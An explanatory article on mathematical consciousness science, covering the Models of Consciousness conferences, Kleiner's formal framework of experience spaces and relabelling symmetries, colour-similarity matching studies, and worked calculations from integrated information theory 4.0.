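# Mathematical consciousness science and the Models of Consciousness conferences

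## What mathematical consciousness science sets out to do

Mathematical consciousness science is a branch of consciousness research that uses mathematics to state theories of consciousness, to analyse the experiments that test those theories, and to describe experience itself. In *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2024), Johannes Kleiner compares its place in consciousness science to that of mathematical physics in physics, and counts more than 200 researchers in the community around it. Kleiner, now at the University of Bamberg, was the lead organiser of the field's first conference, Models of Consciousness, in Oxford in 2019. The conference has since become a series and the field's main meeting place.

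Mathematical consciousness science studies phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Someone who is dreaming has some phenomenal consciousness, while someone under general anaesthesia normally has none. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. Examples are the redness of a tomato as it looks to you and the hurt in a toothache. Kleiner's 2020 framework, which represents experience as a mathematical space, uses "qualia" in a narrower sense than this ordinary one.

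A theory, or model, of consciousness is a hypothesis about how conscious experience relates to the physical world, in practice mostly to the brain. Most consist of words and diagrams. According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

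The difficulty behind the whole programme is that only the subject knows an experience from the inside, so everyone else has to infer it from the outside. If a patient complains of toothache, the dentist infers the pain from her words, her flinch and perhaps a scan. Consciousness researchers are in the same position in every experiment. Their procedures for making the inference are called measures of consciousness, and the simplest is to ask subjects whether they saw the stimulus. Asking works well enough for a picture in full view but becomes unreliable when the picture is barely visible, so researchers have developed other measures for those cases.

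Researchers cannot directly observe the experience that a theory of consciousness predicts, because only the subject has it. Kleiner points out that current neuroscientific theories do not usually predict any change in what the brain does. The only available test is therefore to compare the experience a theory predicts with the experience researchers infer from a measure. If the two disagree, either the theory or the measure could be wrong.

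The field also faces what David Chalmers named the hard problem in 1995, the philosophical question of why neural activity comes with experience at all. Many philosophers think that a formula that assigned the right experience to every brain state would not answer this question.

### From Oxford to Copenhagen

The Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN) held the first Models of Consciousness conference at Oxford's Mathematical Institute from 9 to 12 September 2019. In the conference booklet, *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the organisers described much of the work in this field as going on "in isolation and outside of the academic mainstream". The 37 talks had little in common beyond an interest in formal methods. Roger Penrose argued that conscious understanding is not computation and depends on a physical collapse of quantum states that no computer could reproduce.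 Peter Grindrod described simulations of a cortex with billions of neurons and proposed its internal modes as candidates for feelings. On the first morning, William Marshall presented integrated information theory (IIT), in which a system's consciousness is calculated from how its parts affect one another. About an hour later, Adam Barrett said that the theory's central quantity is not well defined.

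The organisers followed up with a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, titled *Models of Consciousness*. In the call for papers, they required authors to specify in what sense they were using words such as "consciousness" and ruled out submissions that "merely gesture at some general mathematical structure".

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science followed, with a constitution dated 8 January 2021. Its stated goals include working out a shared sense of the field's purpose, and it describes mathematical approaches as complementary to other ones. The second conference took place online in September 2021. Stanford hosted the third in September 2022, with a keynote by Giulio Tononi, the originator of IIT, and a morning on consciousness and AI, according to the programme in OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022). Oxford followed in 2023 and Bamberg in 2024. The sixth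 conference, the first in Asia, was at Hokkaido University in Sapporo. PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 6* (2025) lists it for 30 September to 4 October 2025.

For the seventh Models of Consciousness conference, at the University of Copenhagen from 12 to 16 October 2026, the organisers promised collaborative work "towards a methodological and conceptual consensus" as well as talks. Their announcement, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science's *Models of Consciousness 2026* (2026), named the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics as the inspiration. That precedent is mixed, since physicists still argue about what a quantum measurement is. The organisers' call for talks, the Association's *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026* (2026), described the format as an experiment that would make history in the field if it succeeded. By early December 2026 no account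 of an agreed position had surfaced.

The plan does show that the organisers still considered basic concepts and methods unsettled seven years after the first meeting. Three years earlier, Arsiwalla, Kleiner, Tull and colleagues (2023) had similarly written in *Mathematical and empirical foundations of models of consciousness* that the science had plenty of data and many models but lacked a framework to bring the mathematical and empirical work together.

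The field now has something like an institutional base. In September 2025 the University of Bamberg announced the Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ), which organises its research in themed programmes of a few months each. According to the university's *BAMΞ Concludes First Research Sprint on Mathematical Phenomenology*, the first programme drew close to 500 registered participants to four workshops between November 2025 and March 2026. Later programmes cover the theory of measurement and AI consciousness.

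### Kleiner's agenda

Kleiner divides the field's work into four parts: theories, the modelling of experiments, concepts and methods, and artificial consciousness. He warns that the selection leans heavily towards his own research. His account is still the fullest published statement of the field's aims.

Theories come first because there are so many of them. Kleiner cites a list by Jonathan Mason of Oxford of at least 39 scientific theories of consciousness. He thinks there are so many because almost nothing constrains a theorist. Anyone who picks out some property or mechanism of the brain, and conjectures that it goes with experience, has a new theory. Consciousness science does not yet have a pattern for what a theory should look like, as physics had in Newtonian mechanics. Mathematicians can help by looking for conditions that every acceptable theory must meet. They can also analyse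 existing theories to find out what the equations commit their proponents to. Sometimes they reformulate a related theory so that others can use it, as Sean Tull, Kleiner and Toby Smithe did for predictive processing, an account of the brain as an organ that constantly predicts its own sensory input. Predictive processing is not itself a theory of consciousness, but several researchers hope to base one on it.

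The second part concerns experiments. Mathematicians do not run them, but they can write down what an experiment consists of. Let D be the collection of possible data sets, such as the button presses in a trial, and let E be the collection of states of consciousness. A measure of consciousness is then a function

inf: D → E

which assigns to each data set the experience that the experimenters infer from it. This looks like mere bookkeeping. But a theory's predictions also land in E, so the theory and the measure now sit in one formal picture, and it becomes possible to prove things about the pair. Some of the field's most uncomfortable results, on whether anyone can test these theories at all, come from doing that.

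Kleiner would like to go further and have a full theory of measurement for consciousness, like those psychology acquired in the twentieth century. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether psychologists measured anything. The majority, centered on the physicist Norman Campbell, rejected the claim that they did. Psychologists responded with their own theories of what makes an assignment of numbers a measurement, and much of their empirical work still relies on these theories. A good theory of measurement should eventually give a field new ways to measure, but Kleiner concedes that consciousness science is nowhere near this.

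Kleiner's category of concepts and methods includes the use of mathematical spaces to describe experience, which has spread through most of the discipline under a confusing variety of names (quality spaces, qualia spaces, Q-spaces, perceptual spaces). It also includes mathematical phenomenology, which formalises the results of phenomenology, the philosophical tradition, going back to Edmund Husserl, of carefully describing experience as the subject lives it. Another borrowed method is the no-go theorem, a proof that certain plausible assumptions cannot all be true. The model is John Bell's 1964 theorem, which showed that quantum theory conflicts with a common-sense picture of localised things in definite states. Kleiner thinks such theorems are useful for drawing attention to their assumptions as well as for their conclusions.

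The last part is artificial consciousness. The association lobbied for faster research on it in 2023, with an open letter in April and a paper for a United Nations advisory body in September. Kleiner lists a dozen open questions, including whether AI systems can feel pain and whether any test could settle that. He thinks a language model's output about its own experience is no evidence either way, because its training text is full of people discussing theirs. He and Tim Ludwig also have a no-go theorem about AI consciousness. Engineers design and verify computer chips to follow preset formal rules exactly. If consciousness must affect how its physical basis behaves, AI systems on present-day chips are not conscious, because the chips are built to exclude any such effect. The conclusion depends on that assumption, and Kleiner does not offer the result as a final answer.

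### Whether mathematics helps

None of this shows that consciousness science needs the mathematics. Kleiner gives several reasons to think it might, some stronger than others.

The reason Kleiner ranks highest is that mathematics allows a fuller description of experience. Many experiments sort trials into seen and not seen, and predicting which doesn't require a mathematical space. But orange also looks more like red than like green, and a theory that predicted only that a subject sees *something* would miss this. A space of colour experiences can record all such relations together. A theory that must also get these relations right explains more and, other things being equal, predicts more. Kleiner's example is global workspace theory, which does not currently account for why an experience has the character it has. Adding the idea that the contents of the workspace completely determine that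 character, and stating it in structural terms, would give the theory new predictions that someone could in principle check.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but in 2024 the gain was still mostly theoretical. Kleiner counted only three theories that use or account for any such structure, and none of them yet yielded the structures that psychologists find in laboratory studies of perception.

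The case from precision is stronger, I think it fair to say, than Kleiner's own ranking suggests.

The argument from precision deserves more prominence than he gives it. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, require two "computational spaces" with distinct patterns of connectivity. That definition is precise enough for experiments on healthy adults. But whether the theory implies that an octopus, a newborn or a computer is conscious depends on exactly what counts as a workspace, which the theory does not yet specify. Precision also makes mistakes easier to find. Barrett could object to IIT's central quantity in 2019 because it was defined by a formula. Precision does not supply evidence, however, so someone who defined a workspace exactly would still have to show that this definition is right and a slightly different one wrong, and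 data from healthy adults may not decide between them.

Ryota Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa have proposed that a theory of consciousness should apply to any physical system, such as a brain, a hurricane or a computer. Kleiner argues that such a theory would almost certainly have to be mathematical, since no other language describes all of those systems. Researchers closer to cognitive science dispute that a theory of consciousness should apply so widely, since nobody expects a theory of human memory to hold for AI systems too. Kleiner calls this a fair point and grants that consciousness might occur only in living things, or might take an entirely different form in machines. But he replies that most theorists seem to want to explain consciousness in general, not just human consciousness.

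That reply describes an ambition that could fail. The argument shows that a universal theory would be mathematical, but it gives no reason to think that the true theory is universal. Some of a universal theory's results would also be hard to check. A formula that accepts a hurricane as input will return an answer, but there is no report from the hurricane to compare it with.

Unification is the weakest of the main reasons for using mathematics to study consciousness. An example is Manuel and Lenore Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, a model in the computer scientist's sense, which combines formal ideas from global workspace theory, predictive processing and several other sources. It shows that one formal model can include ideas from rival theories, but not whether those theories are right about consciousness. Where they disagree about which systems are conscious, a common notation clarifies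 the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Kleiner also hopes, more speculatively, that mathematics could express features of experience that ordinary language can describe only in contradictions, as in some reports from meditation.

Researchers in the field differ in how much they claim for mathematics. The Bamberg researchers write on BAMΞ's website that there is "ample reason to believe" that mathematical contributions are essential to solving the problem of consciousness. Kleiner, who belongs to the same initiative, is more guarded in his survey. He observes that most theories of consciousness are not mathematical and that the science is making good progress anyway. Anyone who wants to formalise a theory therefore needs to justify both the work involved and the effect on the theory's later development. He warns that exactness and devotion to detail "can easily inhibit a progressive research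 programme".

Once a theory has equations, its supporters and critics can spend years studying their properties, even though the underlying idea may need to change. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in words in 1859, decades before the mathematics of population genetics was developed. For the present stage, Kleiner advises theorists to borrow from mathematics the freedom to define a concept exactly as they intend it, and to worry less about detail.

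## How experience is represented as a mathematical space

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner 2019, published in *Entropy* in 2020) proposes a general scheme for representing experience mathematically. The scheme is a framework for theories of consciousness rather than a theory itself, and Kleiner compares it to Lagrangian mechanics, a framework in which physicists write down many different laws. It has to deal with the fact that a theory of consciousness must refer to particular experiences, even though two people have no obvious way to make sure they are referring to the same one.

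### Labels for experiences

Suppose two people look at a clear sky and both call it blue. They can check that they use the same word and that light of the same wavelength reaches their eyes. With a scanner, they might find similar groups of neurons active in both brains. Kleiner argues that none of this establishes that the sky looks the same to both of them. He calls an aspect of experience non-collatable when no reasonable method can establish whether two subjects share it. "Aspect" is deliberately loose and covers any part, property or element of an experience. Kleiner uses "qualia" in a narrower sense, to mean all the non-collatable aspects.

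The definition concerns what experimenters can do, so it applies whether qualia are private by nature or only because of how brains happen to work. Some philosophers expect a mature neuroscience to supply the missing method of comparison, but Kleiner argues that the method must come first, because nobody could infer or test a neuroscientific theory of experience without already being able to compare the experiences it is about.

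He therefore builds his space out of labels. A subject can recognise a quality she has experienced before, such as when artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like the fruit to her. This lets her name each quality and use the name consistently, although another person may use the same name for a different quality.

Names alone would be useless to a scientist, but people can also communicate how their experiences relate to each other. People who cannot compare their experiences of blue can still agree that blue looks more like violet than like yellow. Kleiner takes this point from David Chalmers, who credits the philosopher Moritz Schlick with the observation that people can communicate the form of experience even if they cannot communicate its content. In Kleiner's scheme, subjects choose their labels so that the relations between labels match the relations they experience. The set of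 labels, together with these relations, is the experience space E. (The elements of E are labels here, although E stood for states of consciousness in the earlier formula for measures.) The relations might be similarity, intensity, or the inclusion of one experience in another, and Kleiner also allows other kinds of structure, such as those of category theory.

### Six hues on a ring

A toy example of such a space places red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet on a ring, so that each hue is similar only to its two neighbours.

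A subject may relabel her hues, provided that neighbours stay neighbours. A relabelling that leaves all the structure unchanged is an automorphism, and the automorphisms of E form the group Aut(E). The ring has 12 automorphisms, because the name "red" can go to any of six positions, "orange" must then go to one of the two positions next to it, and these two placements determine the rest.

Two labels are equivalent if some permitted relabelling turns one into the other. The equivalence class of a label e is therefore

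[e] = { s(e) : s ∈ Aut(E) }

A subject who reports e could just as well have reported any other label in the class. Kleiner concludes that ordinary science can refer to the classes but not to their individual members. On the ring, all six labels fall into one class, so a scientist who hears "red" learns only that the subject sees one of the six hues.

Pairs carry more information, because a relabelling must act on both members at once. The 30 ordered pairs of different hues fall into three classes: 12 pairs of neighbours, 12 pairs two steps apart and 6 pairs of opposites. A subject who reports "red, then green" tells the scientist that the second hue is opposite the first.

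Suppose someone finds a way to fix the label "red" across subjects. Two relabellings remain, one that changes nothing and one that swaps orange with violet and yellow with blue. The labels then fall into four classes: red alone, green alone, and the two swapped pairs. Fixing "orange" as well removes the ambiguity, because only the relabelling that changes nothing remains.

The ambiguity comes from the symmetry of the ring, but real colour experience may be less symmetrical. Kleiner models colour experience as a curved three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours represents how different they look. The permitted relabellings are those that preserve all distances, so an asymmetrical space has few of them. Kleiner notes that some sequences of colours might then have only one possible labelling, in which case scientists could study the experiences in them by ordinary means.

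That would still rest on Kleiner's assumption that the subjects all have the same set of colour experiences. If one person had an entirely different set, with the same relations among its members, that person's labels would still match everyone else's perfectly, even though the experiences differed.

In a footnote, Kleiner records a more basic objection from an anonymous referee of the paper. People who cannot compare their experiences of blue may not, strictly speaking, be able to compare their experiences of similarity either. Kleiner answers that his formalism requires relations that people can compare and has to ignore any others. This is a large concession, because without the neighbour relation the ring allows all 720 ways of shuffling six names, and the 30 pairs form a single class.

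In practice, researchers learn about similarity from subjects' reports, which *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes as an unavoidable part of measuring the structure of experience. Two subjects who give the same ratings agree in their judgments, but it is a further assumption that they also experience the same similarities. The whole method depends on this assumption, though it is weaker than assuming that both subjects experience blue in the same way.

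### Laws that relate labels to brain states

A theory of consciousness also has to include physical states. Let P be the set of states in some physical theory, such as patterns of neural activity. Kleiner takes the variables of a theory of consciousness to be a subset of E × P, the set of all pairs of a label and a physical state. With several subjects, there is one copy of E for each. The theory's laws determine which conceivable histories of such pairs can happen. Kleiner leaves open whether experience affects the physical part of a history, the issue of dynamical relevance.

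Since the labels are arbitrary, the laws must not depend on them. If the laws permit a history, they must also permit its relabelled version. Kleiner compares this requirement to general relativity, whose equations hold in any coordinate system. In Definition 6.4, he therefore defines a model of consciousness as a theory on these variables whose laws have the relabellings in Aut(E) as a symmetry, with relabellings chosen independently for each subject.

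Under this definition, a relabelling may change the physical states along with the labels. Kleiner's claim that formal theories can go beyond the equivalence classes depends on this. Ordinary research has to replace labels with classes before it can look for a relation to the brain, whereas a formal theory can relate individual labels to brain states first and remove the arbitrariness of the labels afterwards. The two procedures give different results if relabelling also changes the brain states.

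Suppose the six hues on the ring and six brain states are each numbered 0 to 5, and a theory pairs brain state k with hue k. The theory then permits six of the 36 possible pairs. If the subject shifts all her hue names by one place while the brain states keep their numbers, every permitted pair becomes a forbidden one, so the law depends on her choice of names. Stating the law in terms of equivalence classes of hues would remove this dependence, but all six hues are in one class, so the theory would predict only that the subject sees some hue for any of the six brain states. Kleiner's remedy is to shift the brain states too, so that hue 0 with state 0 becomes hue 1 with state 1, which the theory permits. Under this joint relabelling, the 36 pairs fall into four classes according to how far the hue is from the one the theory assigns, and the theory permits exactly the class at distance zero.

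The gain is smaller than it looks. A subject's brain does not change when she renames her hues, so a scanner would show state 0 before and after. A rival theory that paired brain state k with hue k + 1 would satisfy Definition 6.4 whenever the original did. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, because renaming the hues converts one into the other. Experiments could establish that the same brain state always occurs with the same hue, and which brain states go with neighbouring hues. But ordinary science can already express both findings, using classes of pairs and longer sequences.

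Kleiner acknowledges part of this limit. In his example, the function from brain states to labels specifies only that a given state determines some quale within the class, not which quale the subject has. He writes that the difference between the two procedures can have large empirical consequences, but he does not pair the claim with an experiment that would reveal one.

The remedy also has a drawback. The six-state theory meets Kleiner's definition only if every possible history of brain states remains possible after the shift. If a brain could go from state 0 to state 1 but not from state 5 to state 0, the theory would fail, even if it matched hues to states correctly. There is no reason to expect transitions between brain states to be so symmetric. A less symmetric colour space would require less symmetry in the brain, but it would also have less of the ambiguity that the remedy was meant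 to overcome.

The requirement that laws not depend on arbitrary names is sound on its own, and it has a practical use. Researchers often calibrate colour labels against light of known wavelengths. Kleiner argues that if they then correlate the reported labels with neural activity, they are studying how neural activity relates to wavelength, not to colour experience.

### When a structure belongs to experience

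So far nothing stops a theorist from giving E more structure than experience has. Kleiner tries a Hilbert space, the kind of vector space that quantum theory uses. Adding two vectors could stand for having two experiences at once, such as tasting cheese while smelling wine. But every vector has an opposite that cancels it, so there would have to be an experience that cancels the taste of cheese. Kleiner calls this assumption "utterly beyond empirical justification" and keeps the example for toy models.

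Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, looked for a general test for such structures. They found that recent work mostly relied on two conditions: the elements of the space correspond to aspects of experience, and the axioms of the structure hold. Almost any structure can meet these conditions. For example, any set of colour experiences can have a topology, a structure that describes nearness and continuity, in which every colour is isolated from the rest, but it can also have one in which the colours are not isolated. The two topologies are incompatible, yet both can be shown to meet the conditions without examining any experience. Similarly, if a space with distances qualifies, so does the same space with all its distances doubled.

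Kleiner and Ludwig's own, stricter definition requires every relation or function in the structure to correspond to an aspect of experience. They test for this correspondence using variations, which are changes from one experience to another. An aspect corresponds to a relation if variations change the aspect exactly when they fail to preserve the relation.

Relative similarity passes the test. Suppose a person sees three colour chips, one of them a fixed reference, and the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right chip does. If these two chips swap colours, the relation no longer holds from left to right, and the left chip no longer looks less similar. If both chips take on new colours but the left one is still less similar to the reference, the relation still holds and the left chip still looks less similar. Relative similarity is a strict partial order if it is transitive,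 which Kleiner and Ludwig regard as an empirical question. A topology of regions in the visual field also passes, assuming that people experience the positions in a region as unified.

Kleiner and Ludwig give two reasons why a metric, which assigns a numerical distance to every pair of points, fails to represent experience. The first is that mathematicians construct the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions, and no aspect of experience resembles such a sequence. This is not very convincing, because that construction is only one way to obtain the real numbers, and anything with the same structure would serve equally well. The second, more convincing reason is that orange looks closer to red than green does, but not by any particular number of degrees.

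By this standard, the metric in Kleiner's earlier colour space is a tool for describing colour experience, not part of it. He had already conceded in a footnote that subjects can only rank the distances, not compare their sizes. But the definition doesn't settle such cases by itself. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that anyone experiences a numerical distance between two colours, but a reader who finds through introspection that she does would reach a different conclusion.

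### Matching colours without using their names

Experimenters can investigate whether similarity alone is enough to identify a colour. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity judgments online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind. They checked the reports of colour-blindness with a version of the standard Ishihara test. Participants saw pairs of colours from a set of 93 and judged how different the two looked. The set gives 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant judged more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and estimated one similarity structure per group.

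They then matched pairs of groups using Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. This method uses the distances between colours within each group, without any information about which colours correspond across groups. It looks for a matching in which each colour has the same pattern of distances to the rest of its group as its partner has in the other group. After the matching, the researchers checked how often a colour's partner was the same colour. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

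| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is among the best three | Correct colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The first row suggests that real colour similarity is much less symmetrical than the ring. Two identical rings would have 12 equally good matchings, and the method could not identify the one that pairs every hue with itself.

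The colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did, so careless answers don't explain the failure in the third row. The two kinds of structure are still related. In one pair of groups that the researchers describe in detail, the typical and colour-blind distances had a correlation of 0.66 when compared stimulus by stimulus. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others.

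Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two people to have the same experiences. They also conjecture that people whose structures do not match must have different experiences, which is a stronger reading of the third row than the data alone can support. They warn that similarity judgments may reflect concepts and other knowledge as well as how colours look.

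They use language models as a counterexample to treating a match as proof of shared experience. They report that the colour similarity structure of recent models can be aligned with that of people with typical colour vision, but they don't conclude that the models see colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported a matching rate of only 1.08% between the model and colour-blind people. If a match were enough to show shared experience, people with typical vision would have more in common with GPT-4 than with colour-blind people.

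The study also pools judgments within each group, which treats everyone in the group as having the same structure and would hide one person's unusual colour experience. The researchers estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, did fit a separate space to each participant, using 58 colours, and these spaces helped to predict judgments that were not used in the fitting.

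Some press coverage of this research claimed more than the paper did. The philosopher Keith Allen objects to this coverage in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, quoting a *New Scientist* report of "the strongest evidence yet" that people share colour experiences. He argues that two people could differ in every colour they see while the structure stayed the same. If so, they would give the same similarity ratings, and collecting more ratings would not reveal the difference.

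### Looking for the same structure in the brain

Brain responses to colour are also similar from person to person. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and a colleague, Bartels, recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows. From the recordings, they could predict which colour a person was seeing. Bartels says the result cannot show how it feels to see red.

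Neurophenomenal structuralists hold that neural structure mirrors the structure of experience, and they use this idea to search for the neural basis of what people experience. If colour experiences formed a ring, for example, they would look for neural activity with the same arrangement.

Kleiner is wary of this step and warns of "overlooked assumptions in regard to isomorphisms" in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, published in 2024 as *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves all their relations. Brain states could determine experiences without any such matching. For example, six brain states could each produce a different hue on the ring even if the neural activity for red resembled that for green more than that for orange.

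Finding some matching structure in the brain is also too easy. A researcher can arrange any six distinct brain states in a ring by copying the arrangement of the hues. The claim that the brain mirrors experience is substantive only if it concerns relations between brain states that affect how the brain works. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* proposes that a neural structure is a candidate only if it systematically influences the behaviour, such as similarity judgments, from which researchers infer the structure of experience. This criterion rules out arbitrary arrangements, but it selects the neural structure that explains the judgments. That structure is also the structure of the experience only if the judgments report the experience faithfully.

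## The mathematics of integrated information theory and its restatement in category theory

Comparing the structure of experience with the structure of the brain requires choosing which brain structure to compare. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, provides a way to calculate this structure. He and his colleagues have revised its formulas several times since. According to IIT, a system with the right causal organisation specifies a structure of causes and effects that is identical to an experience. Neurophenomenal structuralists claim only that the structure of experience and the structure of the brain mirror each other.

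### From axioms to formulas

The current version, IIT 4.0, appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and as a journal article in 2023. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that experience exists and add five axioms, properties that they consider true of every conceivable experience. Their example is a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, the bed and her own body. They then turn each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

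| Axiom | Claim about the experience | Requirement on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units respond to causes and produce effects |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the person who has it | The causes and effects lie within the system |
| Information | It is specific: the wall is white | The system selects one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration | Its left side is not a separate experience from its right side | Dividing the system makes a difference |
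| Exclusion | It contains this scene, no less and no more | One definite set of units qualifies |
| Composition | It has parts and relations, such as the body on the bed | Subsets of units have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

The step from axioms to postulates is not a deduction. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation.

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. A system consists of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and changes in discrete steps. For every state an experimenter could put the system in, the table gives the probability of each possible next state. The table includes states the system would never reach by itself, so the result depends on what the system could do as well as on what it does.

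The current state makes some next states more likely than chance. IIT measures this with the formula

ii = p · log₂(p / p₀)

where p is the probability of a next state given the current one, and p₀ is its average probability over all possible current states. The next state with the highest value is the system's effect. A similar formula works backwards from the current state to select the cause.

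The next step is a search for the division that matters least. Each trial division replaces connections between parts of the system with random noise. If q is the probability of the selected effect after the cut, the loss is

φ = p · log₂(p / q)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The calculation does the same for the cause and keeps the smaller loss. The cut that counts is the one that does the least damage relative to the number of possible connections it severs. The loss across this cut is the system's integrated information, φs or "small phi". If φs is zero, the system is not a single whole. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φs can be conscious. Tononi's group calls it a complex.

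The last quantity is Φ, or "big phi". *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced IIT 3.0, in which Φ was itself the loss from dividing a system. In IIT 4.0, Φ is a sum of smaller losses, the φ values of "distinctions" and "relations". Every subset of the complex that has an irreducible cause and effect of its own contributes a distinction. A relation binds causes and effects that concern the same units in the same states. Together, the distinctions and relations form a structure that is supposed to be the quality of the experience, while Φ is supposed to be its quantity.

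### A worked example with two units

This simplified calculation considers only effects and a single cut. Take two units, A and B, each of which is on or off. At every step, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. The current state determines the next one, so p = 1. Now replace the connection from B to A with a coin toss. B still behaves as before, but A ends up in the right state only half the time, so q = 1/2 and the loss is

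1 · log₂(1 / ½) = 1

If each unit copies only itself, the two units have no connection between them to replace, so the probability stays at 1 and the loss is log₂(1) = 0. The two units do not form a whole, although IIT 4.0 allows a single unit to be a minimal complex.

Under the full rules, the pair that copy each other have a φs of 2. Cutting both connections reduces q to 1/4, a loss of 2. The loss per severed connection is the same as for the first cut, and IIT 4.0 breaks such ties in favour of the larger total loss.

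In the pair, if A is on, B was on one step ago and will be on at the next step. A therefore has a cause and an effect, and its distinction has a φ of 1. The same is true of B. The two units together specify nothing that they don't specify separately, so there is no third distinction. A's cause and effect concern the same unit in the same state, which counts as a relation with a φ of 1, and B has one too. The four φ values add up to a Φ of 4. If IIT is right, these two distinctions and two relations are a complete experience, though a very simple one.

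### Larger networks and the cost of the calculation

The journal version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, applies the full calculation to several networks of six units. A ring in which each unit copies the previous one, with some noise, has a Φ of 7.65. A more densely connected lattice, whose units differ in how they combine their inputs, has a Φ of 11,452. Almost all of this comes from its more than 1.5 million relations rather than its 27 distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues see a resemblance between the lattice and the cerebral cortex, but they made no calculations for a real cortex.

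Another of their examples concerns three devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. The devices have the same input-output behaviour and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their wiring differs. One has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third has a φs of zero and splits into three complexes. On this theory, consciousness depends on how a system is built, not on what it does, and critics use this consequence in the unfolding argument against IIT's testability. IIT also does not treat consciousness as a computation, and *Integrated information theory* (2026) points out that the algorithm is a tool for researchers.

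The theory also distinguishes an inactive unit from a disabled one. In a network of five units, Φ was 22.26 with one unit on and somewhat lower with it off. Fixing that unit off, so that it could no longer switch on, reduced Φ to 3.35. Under the theory, inactive neurons should therefore contribute to experience in a way that disabled neurons cannot.

The calculation soon becomes impossible as the system grows. A system of n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 two-way splits, which is 511 for 10 units and 524,287 for 20. These figures are a minimum, because *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) also allows three or more parts and cuts that work in only one direction. The search covers every subset of units as a candidate system and, in principle, every scale from atoms to brain regions. For 20 on-off units, the transition table alone has about a million rows and a million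 columns. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, so experimenters use simpler measures inspired by the theory.

### IIT as a map from systems to experiences

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, rebuilt IIT 3.0 to separate its essential mathematics from its auxiliary tools. They describe the theory as a map

𝔼: Sys → Exp

from physical systems to experience spaces. The map assigns each system a space of possible experiences, and each state of the system one experience in that space.

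They found that the calculation needs surprisingly little. A physical system must have states, subsystems and a set of possible cuts. An experience space must have an intensity for each experience, a distance between any two, and a way to scale an experience up or down. The core of the theory is then a single definition:

φ(e) = the smallest distance between e and what e becomes under any cut

The calculation applies this definition first to the causes and effects of each subset of units, and then to the collection of them all. It selects the subsystem with the highest value, Φ, which is the intensity of the resulting experience.

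All the other components can be replaced. The scheme reproduces IIT 3.0 exactly when it uses that theory's probabilities and distances. When it uses quantum states instead, it gives the quantum version that Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti had proposed in 2018. IIT is therefore one member of a family of theories, and evidence that consciousness requires integration would not show which member is correct.

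The reconstruction does not settle what it means for a mathematical structure to be an experience. Kleiner objects that the non-collatable aspects of experience rule out a one-to-one match between experiences and mathematical objects. A defender of IIT could reply that the theory itself supplies the match, but then the match is an assumption of the theory, and comparing reports would not confirm it.

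### Whether the numbers are well defined

The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the axioms are not self-evident and that others have too little content to constrain a theory of consciousness. The axioms also do not determine the theory's formulas. For example, the claim that experience is unitary does not imply that the formulas must use a logarithm, or a minimum over cuts weighted by the number of connections.

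IIT 4.0 partly answers this by using the only measure of information that has three stated properties: it is zero exactly when the system makes no difference, it rises when the system gains reliable units and falls when it gains noise, and it concerns specific states. This is an improvement, but the properties are much more exact than the axioms, so a critic can now ask why a measure of consciousness should have them.

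The axioms of IIT leave some mathematical choices open, as the two versions of IIT 4.0 show. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues fixed all units outside the candidate system in their current state. In the journal article, they averaged over the possible earlier states of those units when calculating causes. The axioms stayed the same, but the φs reported for one unit in a three-unit example fell from 0.06 to 0.04. The article still lists the treatment of outside units as an open choice.

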